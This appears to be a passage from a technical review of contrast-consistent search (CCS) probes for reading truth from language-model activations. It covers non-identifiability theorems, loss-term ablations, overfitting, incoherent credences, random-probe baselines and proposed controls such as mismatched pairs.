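Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss alone can't identify truth. Their theorems apply to any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however arbitrary. Let $g(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

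*Theorem 1.* For every such feature, there is a probe with zero loss whose averaged prediction is $g(q)$ on every question.

*Proof.* Let the probe output $p^+ = g(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - g(q)$. The outputs sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is zero, so the confidence term is zero too. The averaged prediction is $\tfrac{1}{2}[g(q) + g(q)] = g(q)$.

For example, suppose the feature is whether the city in a question begins with a vowel. The probe then outputs 1 for "Is Oslo in Norway? Yes" and 0 for the same question with "No". For Paris, it outputs 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", whichever country the question names. The probe is perfectly consistent and completely certain, but which answer it scores as 1 depends only on the city's first letter.

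The outputs of a real probe never quite reach 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers outputs in between. It uses a corrected confidence term, because the original one rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1:

$$\min(p^+,\; p^-,\; 1-p^+,\; 1-p^-)^2$$

With this correction, the best constant output is either 0.4 or 0.6, so the loss no longer leans towards "false".

*Theorem 2.* For any probe whose averaged prediction is never exactly 0.5, and any yes-or-no feature $g$, there is another probe with the same loss whose answers match $g$ on every question.

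*Proof.* Keep the outputs for questions where the probe's answer already matches $g$. For the others, replace $p^+$ with $1-p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1-p^-$. The quantity inside the consistency term only changes sign:

$$(1-p^+) - \left[1-(1-p^-)\right] = -\left[p^+ - (1-p^-)\right]$$

Its square is therefore the same. The confidence term takes the minimum of the same four numbers in a different order, so it doesn't change either. The averaged prediction becomes

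$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-p^+) + p^-\right] = 1 - \tilde p$$

This is on the other side of 0.5, so the answer flips and now matches $g$.

Because of these theorems, a low loss can't show that a probe tracks truth. Someone could turn an accurate truth probe into the vowel probe without changing its loss on any question.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems do not show that a linear probe can express all of these classifiers. The vowel probe, for example, has to output 1 when the city begins with a vowel and the answer is "Yes", or when it begins with a consonant and the answer is "No". This has the same form as the earlier negation example, so a linear probe can do it only if the network has already combined the first letter with the answer.

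Combining a question with its answer is obviously useful to a network for determining whether the answer is right, but of little use for first letters. A narrower version of the original claim is therefore still tenable. Truth may be one of only a few features that a network itself computes and that differ between the members of a pair. This is a claim about how language models work, and the loss provides no support for it. Even if it is true, a linear probe has enough capacity to fit nearly arbitrary answers on a small training set.

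The theorems also don't show which classifier training will find. That depends on the model, the prompt, the starting weights and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason to expect these to make a classifier that tracks knowledge more likely. In their experiments, CCS sometimes learned a planted feature instead of the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues suspected that CCS finds the most prominent feature, meaning the one that accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Burns and colleagues had already tested a simpler method with no consistency term. They subtracted the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations and took the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which the differences vary most. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS, and Burns and colleagues took this as a sign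 that truth is prominent in language models. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict, and concluded that the consistency condition contributes little.

### What each part of the loss contributes

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested this by removing one loss term at a time. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B with 30 random starts and used the corrected confidence term. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five datasets where CCS works well.

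| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon product reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the consistency term, which expresses the law of probability, lowered scores by at most 6 points, while removing the confidence term lowered them by 26 to 35. Burns and colleagues had added the confidence term only to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Schouten and Bloem therefore tried to prevent that instead by fixing the length of the weight vector, so that it couldn't shrink to zero, and by removing directions in which the training activations don't vary. With both changes, probes trained on consistency alone still scored only 58% to 74%.

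The confidence term rewards outputs close to 0 or 1, which require $w \cdot \tilde h$ to be far from zero. If the weights have a fixed length, this favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained on confidence alone pointed towards the first principal component of the activations, with an average cosine similarity above 0.5 (1 would be the same direction). Probes trained on consistency alone had almost no component in the directions of highest variance. Much of CCS's accuracy on these datasets came from truth being prominent in the activations.

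But this experiment used conditions that favored the confidence term. Its CCS scores match those Schouten and Bloem report for the answer token, such as "positive". At that token, the first principal component of the differences was about as accurate as CCS on all five datasets, so consistency could add little accuracy.

The results differed at the full stop after the answer. The first principal component scored 56% on number comparisons, 51% on cities and 53% on Amazon reviews, while the median CCS probe scored 92%, 98% and 93%. Truth was still easy to read there, but it lay along the second or fourth component. This is good evidence that CCS can do more than find the most prominent contrast. How closely CCS agrees with the simpler method depends on where researchers read the activations.

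### Relative contrast consistency

Schouten and Bloem also explain why the consistency term fails alone. Let $s^+ = w \cdot \tilde h^+$ and $s^- = w \cdot \tilde h^-$ be the positions of a pair along some direction. Suppose the positions are 2 and −1.8 along one direction, which clearly separates the pair, and 0.01 and 0.01 along another, which doesn't separate it at all. Without a bias, the probe outputs 0.88 and 0.14 for the first direction, which sum to 1.02, and 0.5025 twice for the second, which sum to 1.005. The consistency term is therefore about 20 times smaller for the second direction. When activations hardly vary along a direction, all outputs are close to 0.5, so any two of them sum to nearly one.

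They propose relative contrast consistency instead. The sum $s^+ + s^-$ should be small compared with the positions themselves. One version subtracts the variation of the sums from the variation of the individual positions, adding over all pairs:

$$\sum_i \left[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\right] - \sum_i (s_i^+ + s_i^-)^2 = -2\sum_i s_i^+ s_i^-$$

This is large when the members of each pair lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. It is 7.2 for the good direction in the example and −0.0002 for the useless one. The other version divides instead of subtracting:

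$$\frac{\sum_i (s_i^+ + s_i^-)^2}{\sum_i \left[(s_i^+)^2 + (s_i^-)^2\right]}$$

The ratio is 0 when the members of each pair are exact opposites and 2 when they are identical. In the example it is 0.006 for the good direction and 2 for the useless one. Doubling all the positions would quadruple the difference but leave the ratio unchanged, so only the difference favors prominent contrasts.

Finding the best direction is now an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution. For the difference version, researchers add up the products of the paired activations in a matrix:

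$$M = -\sum_i \left(\tilde h_i^+ \tilde h_i^{-\top} + \tilde h_i^- \tilde h_i^{+\top}\right)$$

For a direction $w$ of length one, $w^\top M w$ equals the difference above. The eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions it stretches or shrinks without turning, and each eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction with the strongest contrast. The second has the strongest contrast among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. Finding these directions requires no random starting weights or repeated runs, though the sign of each is still arbitrary.

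Both versions matched CCS almost exactly on datasets where CCS was stable. Where CCS depended on the starting weights, their accuracy usually fell between those of its best and worst runs. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, CCS accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90%, with a median of 86%. The difference version scored 82% and the ratio version 73%. The reformulation therefore makes the result reproducible but not more accurate.

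It also produces the whole list of eigenvalues, called the spectrum, which shows how many contrasts the pairs contain. If the members of each pair differ in only one feature that the network represents, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for the Amazon reviews. For SNLI, the eigenvalues declined more gradually, and Schouten and Bloem saw flatter spectra like this on the datasets where CCS gave unreliable results. Unreliable results can therefore be a sign that the pairs differ in several ways, any of which a probe might learn.

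In one experiment, they introduced several contrasts on purpose by writing four statements about each city, naming the right or the wrong country, with and without "not". The first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the claim would be true without the "not", and the third by whether "not" was present. Unlike the network in the negation example, Llama-2-7B therefore had a direction for the truth of the whole statement, which a linear probe could read directly.

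The spectrum doesn't show what each contrast means. Schouten and Bloem could name the three directions because they knew which statements were true and which contained "not". On another dataset, COPA, they had to read the examples to discover that the strongest contrast wasn't truth.

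## Does a consistency-trained probe overfit its training pairs

A consistency-trained probe can overfit even though it sees no labels to memorize. CCS trains a probe to give the two members of each training pair opposite scores. A linear probe with enough weights can do this for almost any assignment of answers to the questions, so its outputs can be coherent on the training pairs but contradictory on new ones. Roger (2023) observed such contradictions in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*.

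### What a linear probe can fit

Take $n$ contrast pairs whose centred activations $\tilde h_i^+$ and $\tilde h_i^-$ have $d$ entries. Centring makes the "Yes" activations sum to zero, and likewise the "No" activations. If the $2n$ vectors have no other linear dependencies, they span $2n-2$ dimensions. As long as $2n-2 \le d$, some weight vector $w$ then produces any scores $s_i^+ = w \cdot \tilde h_i^+$ and $s_i^- = w \cdot \tilde h_i^-$ that satisfy

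$$\sum_i s_i^+ = 0 \qquad \sum_i s_i^- = 0$$

Now pick any pattern of answers in which $k$ questions get "Yes" and the other $n-k$ get "No", with at least one of each. For some positive number $c$, set

$$s_i^+ = \begin{cases} c/k & \text{if the answer is "Yes"} \\ -c/(n-k) & \text{if the answer is "No"} \end{cases} \qquad s_i^- = -s_i^+$$

Both sums are zero, so a suitable $w$ exists. With no bias, the two outputs for each pair sum to one because $\sigma(-s) = 1-\sigma(s)$, so the consistency term is zero. As $c$ grows, the outputs approach 0 and 1, and the confidence term approaches zero. The probe can therefore bring the CCS loss as close to zero as we like for any of $2^n-2$ patterns, whichever answers are correct.

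For three questions with the pattern "Yes", "Yes", "No" and $c = 10$, the probe gives the "Yes" inputs scores of 5, 5 and −10. The average loss is about 0.00003, and the other five mixed patterns can reach the same loss.

For activations with 4,096 entries, the condition holds for up to 2,049 pairs, or 4,098 activations. This is almost the same as the limit of 4,097 labelled points in Cover's count. The argument doesn't require the two members of a pair to concern the same question, so the probe could fit mismatched pairs just as well.

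Burns and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from most datasets and trained on 60% of them. With one prompt wording, this gives 600 pairs, which span at most 1,198 dimensions. If a model's hidden states have 4,096 entries, the probe's weights can change in at least 2,898 dimensions without affecting any training output, though these changes may affect outputs on new questions. Schouten and Bloem removed such unused directions and fixed the length of the weights. This changed the accuracy of CCS with both loss terms by at most one point on their five datasets, so the unused directions did little harm there.

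Burns and colleagues usually trained on all their prompt wordings at once, about nine per dataset, which gave them roughly 5,400 pairs. A probe can't fit every possible pattern in that many pairs, but it can still overfit them.

### What centring and weight decay prevent

The only patterns centring rules out are "Yes" to every question and "No" to every question. After centring, each group's average score equals the bias, so a linear probe can't put every "Yes" input above zero and every "No" input below it. It could still answer "Yes" to 599 of 600 questions by giving the remaining one a very negative score.

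Even this restriction doesn't apply to a multilayer probe, which can separate two groups with the same mean if their shapes differ. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS probes with one hidden layer of 100 units on factual statements and their negations. At one layer of LLaMA 30B, the average output was 0.990 for statements without a negation and 0.012 for statements with one, even after they centred and rescaled the two groups. The loss was only 0.003, but accuracy was 57%. At an earlier layer, the probe didn't separate the statements by negation. Its loss was still only 0.013 and its accuracy was 50%, so it had found some other contrast unrelated to truth.

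Centring also prevents the probe from giving the right answers if they are all "Yes" or all "No". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested this with solutions to school mathematics problems. CCS did significantly worse after training only on correct solutions than after training on a balanced set. After training only on incorrect solutions, it did about as well as with the balanced set or better, which surprised the researchers. Centring removes only the average, so the probe may have used differences in how clearly wrong the solutions were. This doesn't explain why training on correct solutions gave a worse result.

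Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favours prominent contrasts over arbitrary patterns that the probe can fit only with large weights. For example, a weight vector of length 0.5 gives a score of 5 to an activation that lies 10 units from the centre along its direction. If the activation lies only 0.1 units away, the vector needs a length of 50 to give the same score. Weight decay also keeps the loss from reaching zero, since that would require the weights to grow without limit.

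Weight decay restrains the weights only weakly in CCS. Burns and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for 1,000 passes through the data, and Roger gives the weight decay as 0.01, so each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999 before adding the update from the loss. With one step per pass, decay alone would shrink the weights by about 10% over all of training. Even so, removing it made the loss on held-out questions much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat.

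### Why accuracy can survive incoherence

A probe's answers and its coherence depend on different parts of the activations. The averaged prediction is above 0.5 exactly when the "Yes" input scores higher than the "No" input, so the answer depends on the difference

$$s^+ - s^- = w \cdot (\tilde h^+ - \tilde h^-)$$

Without a bias, the outputs sum to one only when the sum of the scores is zero:

$$s^+ + s^- = w \cdot (\tilde h^+ + \tilde h^-) = 0$$

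Content that the two inputs share, such as the topic of the question, cancels in their difference but counts twice in their sum. Training can find weights that cancel the shared content of the training pairs, but those weights may not cancel the new content in new questions.

Suppose the shared content adds 4 to both scores on a new question, while truth adds 1 to the "Yes" score and subtracts 1 from the "No" score. The scores are then 5 and 3, and the outputs are 0.993 and 0.953. The probe gives the right answer, but it gives both "Yes" and "No" a probability of being true close to 1, and its loss on this pair is 1.80. A probe could make this mistake on every held-out question and still have perfect accuracy.

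### Held-out loss in Roger's experiments

Roger reran CCS on UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and on GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text. For each model, he kept the datasets on which a supervised linear probe reached at least 90% accuracy and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

A single CCS probe trained on all of a model's datasets was about as accurate as separate probes for each dataset, which is good evidence that CCS finds something the datasets share. But the held-out loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every input. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, many of UnifiedQA's averaged predictions for held-out questions were near 0.5. According to Roger, the probe often gave both answers a high probability of being true, or both a low one. Accuracy stayed high because the probe usually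 gave the right answer the higher probability.

A loss above 0.2 doesn't prove incoherence. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent, but their loss is 0.25. Only an average loss above 0.25 guarantees that some pairs are incoherent, so Roger's diagnosis depends on the outputs as well as the threshold. Reporting the consistency and confidence terms separately, as Levinstein and Herrmann do, would make the cause of a high loss easier to see.

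The original paper included a histogram of confident predictions on COPA, and Burns confirmed in a reply to Roger that it came from the training questions. He didn't consider the distinction between training and test data essential, because CCS needs no labels and researchers can always add the questions they care about to the training set. Burns sees the method as a way to sort statements into two groups and cares mostly about whether the groups are right. Another commenter objected that most papers on unsupervised learning do use a test set.

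Burns's reply is reasonable for accuracy, but it doesn't help with coherence. If researchers train on the questions they care about, the probe may be coherent on them only because it was fitted to them. A low loss on those questions would then be weak evidence about the model's beliefs.

Accuracy didn't always carry over either. When Roger added phrases such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer, while supervised probes were unaffected. CCS did better eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer mainly keeps what the model needs to predict the next token.

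More recent studies report few results comparable to Roger's held-out losses. Schouten and Bloem, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* all give their main results as accuracy or AUROC, which can be high even if the outputs contradict each other.

### Random probes as a baseline

Roger also tested CCS probes with random starting weights and no training, and they averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. The sign choice explains only about two of the 25 points above chance. Most of the rest must come from the activations and the way contrast pairs isolate truth. The difference between the two members of a pair cancels their shared content, so truth can account for much of what remains. A random direction almost always points slightly towards or away from the truth direction.

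An idealized calculation gives a sense of scale. Let $r$ be the length of the truth component in the differences, divided by the typical length of everything else in them. Assume that everything else is normally distributed noise, spread evenly over all directions. Along a random direction, truth and noise then contribute independent amounts whose typical sizes have the ratio $r$. With the better sign, the answer is wrong only when the noise outweighs truth and points the other way. The average accuracy over many random probes is

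$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan r}{\pi}$$

In this model, random probes would average 53% for $r = 0.1$, 75% for $r = 1$ and 90% for $r = 3$. At $r = 1$, truth contributes as much to the differences as everything else combined.

Roger therefore argues that researchers should compare CCS with random probes instead of with 50%. Burns agrees, but disputes the description of CCS as better "not by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95%, for example, removes four fifths of the errors. He also doubts that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets, and recalls one earlier test in which they scored close to chance. In his example, though, training contributes only 20 of the 45 points above chance. Burns and colleagues also report that a single contrast pair was sometimes enough for good accuracy, but given how well random probes can do, it is unclear how much of that accuracy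 came from training.

Not all later studies include the random-probe baseline. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which Roger co-wrote, does include it, and uses labels to choose the better sign for both the random probes and CCS. But the activations come from the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified mathematics problems, which could favour CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* compares its method with CCS but not with random probes. It reports 53% accuracy for CCS on the Alpaca benchmark, using the best layer and the better sign. Random probes might reach that figure with the same choices.

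The average AUROC of random probes is almost uninformative if their signs aren't chosen. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used random directions as a control for probes that distinguish test prompts from ordinary user requests. Across six models and ten seeds, the random directions' AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer. But reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and both directions are equally likely, so the expected average is 0.5 for any data. The small variation around 0.5 is more useful evidence. If half the random probes had scored 0.8 and half 0.2, the average would still have been 0.5, but choosing the better sign would have given 0.8 every time.

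### Twenty directions and twenty bits

Roger next tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. Following an idea from Nora Belrose, he trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. When he trained on all datasets combined, average accuracy declined only slightly from the first probe to the last. The decline was especially small on UnifiedQA, where accuracy fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second.

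Ordinary CCS nevertheless found roughly the same direction with different seeds, at least on datasets where it was accurate. Roger considered a cosine similarity of 0.4 already quite large. Two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.03 in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 in GPT-J's 4,096. But a similarity of 0.4 means an angle of 66 degrees, so directions that are "roughly the same" in this sense can still differ a lot.

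If few features behave like truth, as Burns expected, a few bits should be enough to identify a model's beliefs. Naming one of 20 directions takes only 4.3 bits. Roger argued that at least 20 bits are necessary because combinations of good directions are often good too, and specifying a combination takes one bit per direction to mark it as in or out. He gives little evidence that combinations are often good, since he mentions experiments on them but does not present the results.

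Burns replied that the number of directions matters less than whether they give different answers. If true and false statements form two well-separated groups, many boundaries can separate them, and choosing among boundaries that agree on every question requires no further information. Accuracy doesn't show whether they agree, since two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% on the same questions could agree on anywhere from 83% to 99% of them. The 20-bit argument therefore counts weight vectors rather than distinct sets of beliefs. To test whether the choice matters, researchers would have to measure how often the 20 probes disagree, particularly on questions where the model's own answer may be wrong.

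Roger also removed from the activations the single direction connecting the average true input to the average false input. Both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50% accuracy. He concluded that this direction contained all the information about truth that a linear probe could use, and that the 20 good directions were not due to redundancy in the data.

Two commenters challenged this interpretation. Alex Mennen imagined activations in which every entry records the same quantity with a little independent noise. Each entry alone is a nearly perfect probe, and the entries are at right angles to each other. Yet subtracting the average of the entries from each one removes all information about the quantity. Redundant data can therefore produce both of Roger's results. Roger replied that this depends on the definition of redundancy.

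The other commenter suggested that the ablation result might follow from linear algebra rather than from anything specific to language models or CCS. Made-up data with two informative dimensions behaved the same way. Removing the direction gives true and false inputs the same average, so a supervised linear probe trained on those inputs with cross-entropy has its lowest loss when all its weights are zero, wherever the data came from.

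Roger answered that outliers can create exceptions. Suppose nine true statements lie at 1 and one at −9, while nine false statements lie at −1 and one at 9. Both groups average zero, but a boundary at zero classifies 90% of the statements correctly. Cross-entropy training would still not find that boundary. The supervised probes' drop to chance was therefore largely predictable, so it gives little support to Roger's conclusion about redundancy or to Burns's suggestion that the model has only one functionally distinct truth feature.

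### Reading the output as a credence

Averaging the two outputs hides contradictions between them. Each probe below answers "Yes", and the last three have the same averaged prediction.

| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Averaged prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.58 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

Only the second row could represent a credence of 54%. In the third, the probe assigns both answers a high probability of being true, and in the fourth it assigns both a low one. Someone who sees only the average can't distinguish these cases from real uncertainty. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) argues that a probe with incoherent truth assignments has failed to reveal what a model judges or believes. By that standard, high accuracy isn't enough to justify reading a probe's outputs as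 credences. Researchers also need to check whether the two outputs sum to one on questions outside the training set.

Other measures of coherence can mislead. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* acknowledges that CCS scores need not sum to one and proposes a Contradiction Index. The index multiplies the "Yes" outputs for a statement and its opposite, does the same for the "No" outputs, and adds the two products. A lower index is meant to indicate less contradiction. But coherent credences of 0.7 and 0.3 give an index of 0.42, while a probe that outputs 0.1 for all four inputs gets 0.02, even though its outputs for both "Yes" and "No" are low for each statement.

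A credence should also be intermediate when a question has no factual answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements. Some methods reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. But for every method that used no labels from the test tasks, including CCS, the mathematics contributed less than 60% of the variation in scores. A figure of 50% would mean that scores for the political claims varied just as much.

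## What can replace random labels when training uses none

A control task changes a probe by changing the labels the probe learns from. CCS trains without labels, so random labels can't affect its probe. A control for CCS has to change something its training uses, such as the wording of the inputs, the way they are paired or the network that produces the activations.

### Why shuffling labels leaves the probe unchanged

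Suppose researchers run CCS twice on the same contrast pairs with the same random starting weights, but shuffle the reference labels before the second run. The loss depends only on the activations and the probe's weights, so both runs produce the same probe and only its score changes. If the researchers fixed the sign beforehand, the probe's expected accuracy on balanced shuffled labels is 50%, whatever property it reads, so selectivity would again give no information beyond accuracy.

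Randomly swapping the two members of a pair doesn't work either. Both terms of the CCS loss are symmetric in $p^+$ and $p^-$, so swapping centred activations doesn't change the loss. Swapping them before centring does, but each group then contains both "Yes" and "No" inputs. Subtracting the group means therefore no longer removes the effect of those words, and the probe can learn to tell "Yes" from "No".

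Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, proves a similar result for a simpler method, which takes the top direction of the differences between paired activations. The pairs are sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Let $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$ be the activations for pair $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the labels call sentence A true and −1 if they call sentence B true. The difference between the "true" and the "false" activation is

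$$d_i = s_i\,(h_i^A - h_i^B)$$

The top direction is the vector $v$ of length one that maximizes

$$\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2 = \sum_i s_i^2\left[v \cdot (h_i^A - h_i^B)\right]^2 = \sum_i \left[v \cdot (h_i^A - h_i^B)\right]^2$$

Because $s_i^2$ is always 1, the labels drop out. Every labelling gives the same sum for every $v$, and therefore the same top direction.

The proof holds only for the raw differences. Ordinary principal component analysis first subtracts their average, and the average of "true" minus "false" depends on the labels. The version that Burns and colleagues tested avoids this problem because it always subtracts "No" from "Yes", and centring has already made the average of those differences zero.

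Labels can also enter before training. Vicidomini points out that someone has to know the facts to write a pair with one true and one false sentence. Adding "Yes" and "No" to a question doesn't require knowing the answer.

### What shuffling still tests

Researchers often use labels after training to choose the probe's sign and the layer it reads. Both choices raise the score of a useless probe, and researchers can measure the increase by repeating the choices with shuffled labels.

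If a probe guesses at random on $n$ items and researchers report the better of the two signs, its average accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

For 100 items this is 54%, and about 6% of such probes reach 60% or more. The advantage disappears if researchers choose the sign on one set of items and measure accuracy on another. They can also avoid labels altogether by using compound statements, as Burns and colleagues suggested. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

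Choosing the layer can matter more. If a probe guessed independently at each of 29 layers, picking the best layer and sign on 100 items would give an average accuracy between 61% and 62%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is lower. Shuffling is a practical way to estimate it.

Vicidomini tested the top direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using 45 pairs of common facts. It reached an AUROC of 0.938 at the best layer. Vicidomini then randomly swapped "true" and "false" within the pairs 200 times, repeating the procedure each time, including the search over layers. The shuffled runs averaged 0.588, above the chance level of 0.5, and 5% of them exceeded 0.664. None reached 0.938, so a lucky choice of layer can't explain the result.

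These thresholds apply only to the dataset that produced them. On 250 pairs from two harder collections, the top direction reached 0.638, higher than any shuffled run on those pairs. The same score would not have been unusual among the shuffled runs on 45 pairs, because chance results vary more in a smaller dataset.

If a probe passes this test, its agreement with the labels is not luck. Training may still have contributed nothing, because a random probe can also pass if the contrast pairs isolate truth well enough.

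### Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* uses a control that changes the text instead of the labels. It tested CCS on 16 language models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset has 625 pairs of harmful and safe statements, where one statement negates the other. The researchers added "Yes" and "No" to every statement and trained CCS probes at each layer. For the control, they replaced "not" with "ttt".

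In one example from the preprint of *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, "Men should not show vulnerability" becomes "Men should ttt show vulnerability". Its safe counterpart, "Men can show vulnerability and be respected", stays the same. If "ttt" has no effect on the model, the two statements now agree. A probe that still separates them must be using something other than the negation.

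The study measured the change with the Contradiction Index and a second score, Polar Consistency. Polar Consistency compares two outputs that should be equal, the one for the safe statement with "Yes" and the one for the harmful statement with "No". It does the same for the other two inputs and takes half the sum of the squared differences. The score becomes negative if the "Yes" and "No" inputs favour different statements.

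In models with at least two billion parameters, replacing "not" changed Polar Consistency by an average of 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. Switching between negated and reworded statements changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The researchers conclude that the scores respond to meaningful negation rather than surface patterns.

This is reasonable evidence that the probes' outputs depend on the word "not". Some probes would fail this test. Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative statements that had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. It usually scored false negated statements above true ones, as if "not" were absent, so replacing "not" should hardly affect it.

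However, the control keeps the contradiction that CCS uses in training. "Men should ttt show vulnerability" still appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", and these answers contradict each other. The control breaks only the relation between the harmful and the safe statement, which the CCS loss never compares.

The size of the change is also hard to interpret. Polar Consistency is zero both when the outputs agree perfectly and when all four are 0.5. The comparison includes only models that reached 62.5% accuracy in some group of layers, and calculating that accuracy requires labels. Replacing a negation with "ttt" also makes the sentence strange. A sentence such as "Men should not ttt show vulnerability" would help separate the two effects, because it is just as strange but keeps its negation. The preprint reports tests with other replacements, including "moo", "432" and a row of slashes.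 In small models the effect varied with the replacement, and the slashes made both scores ineffective.

A closer counterpart to a control task would put the marker "ttt" inside the contrast pair. Researchers could train CCS on pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and then on pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is ttt in France". Centring would remove the average effect of "not" or "ttt". If the model ignores "ttt", both sentences in the second pair are true, so a probe that reads truth can't give them opposite scores. A probe that is equally coherent on new pairs of both kinds must be using something other than truth. No study appears to have tried this.

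### Mismatched pairs

Researchers could also leave every input unchanged and pair the "Yes" activation for one question with the "No" activation for another, for example "Is Paris in France? Yes" with "Is Oslo in Spain? No". Both sets of activations stay the same, including their means and directions of variation. This breaks the logical link between the two answers in a pair, because they can now both be true or both be false.

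Along any centred direction, this destroys coherence on average. Let $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations for question $i$, and let $\pi(i)$ be the question that supplies its new "No" partner. In a random re-matching, each of the $n$ "No" activations is equally likely to be the partner, so the expected sum of the products is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i s_i^+ s_{\pi(i)}^-\right] = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i s_i^+\right)\left(\sum_j s_j^-\right) = 0$$

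Coherent pairs have negative products because their two members lie on opposite sides of zero. After re-matching, Schouten and Bloem's ratio, which is 0 for exact opposites and 2 for identical positions, has an expected value of 1 because centring makes both sums zero. This holds for every direction along which the activations vary, including one that tracks truth perfectly.

The CCS loss differs slightly because it also depends on how confident the probe is. The table shows what the loss would be for several idealized probes on a large test set where half of the correct answers are "Yes" and half of the cities begin with a vowel. Each probe stays the same while the pairing changes.

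| Probe | True pairs | Mismatched pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Outputs 0.7 for correct answers, 0.3 for wrong ones | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Outputs 1 for "Yes", 0 for "No" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs 1 for vowel cities, 0 for others, whatever the answer | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Outputs 1 for vowel cities with "Yes" and other cities with "No", otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

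The probe that reads only "Yes" or "No" has a perfect loss on true pairs, but its loss doesn't rise on mismatched pairs, which shows that it ignores the question. Levinstein and Herrmann's multilayer probe, which mainly detected negation, would very likely fail in the same way. The probe that reads only the city has a higher loss on true pairs than on mismatched ones, because it gives the same output for both answers to a question.

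The last probe, from Farquhar and colleagues' theorem, does exactly as well as the perfect truth probe. Passing the test therefore shows that a probe's coherence depends on both inputs being about the same question, but not that the probe detects truth.

Researchers could also train a new probe on mismatched pairs. They would have to compare losses on held-out pairs, because a linear probe with enough weights can fit either kind in training. *Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2026) gives a formula for how much structure appears in random pairings by chance. It rescales two sets of measurements so that all $d$ directions in each set are uncorrelated and have the same variance. After random re-matching, the squared correlations between the two sets have an expected total of

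$$\frac{d^2}{n-1}$$

With 600 pairs, the total is 0.67 for 20 directions and 27 for 128 directions. A single perfect contrast would contribute 1. A probe that searches many directions can therefore find a lot of apparent opposition in mismatched training pairs, but that opposition won't carry over to new pairs.

No study appears to have tested CCS with mismatched pairs, but statisticians have long used the idea. *A General Framework for Association Analysis of Heterogeneous Data* (2017), for instance, shuffles the rows of one dataset but not the other, which removes the association between the datasets while preserving the structure of each.

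Brain researchers often remove the effects of variables such as age and sex before looking for correlations. *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis* (Winkler, Renaud and colleagues, 2020) shows that this makes the rows depend on one another, so a simple shuffle produces too many false positives. Plain centring is harmless because it treats all rows alike, but removing the effect of topic from the activations before re-matching them could cause the same problem.

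A simple shuffle is also suitable only for testing the strongest correlation. Winkler and colleagues explain that a test of a weaker one must account for those already found. The same limit applies to Schouten and Bloem's spectrum. Re-matching could test whether the pairs contain any contrast at all, but testing for a second or third contrast would require a more careful procedure.

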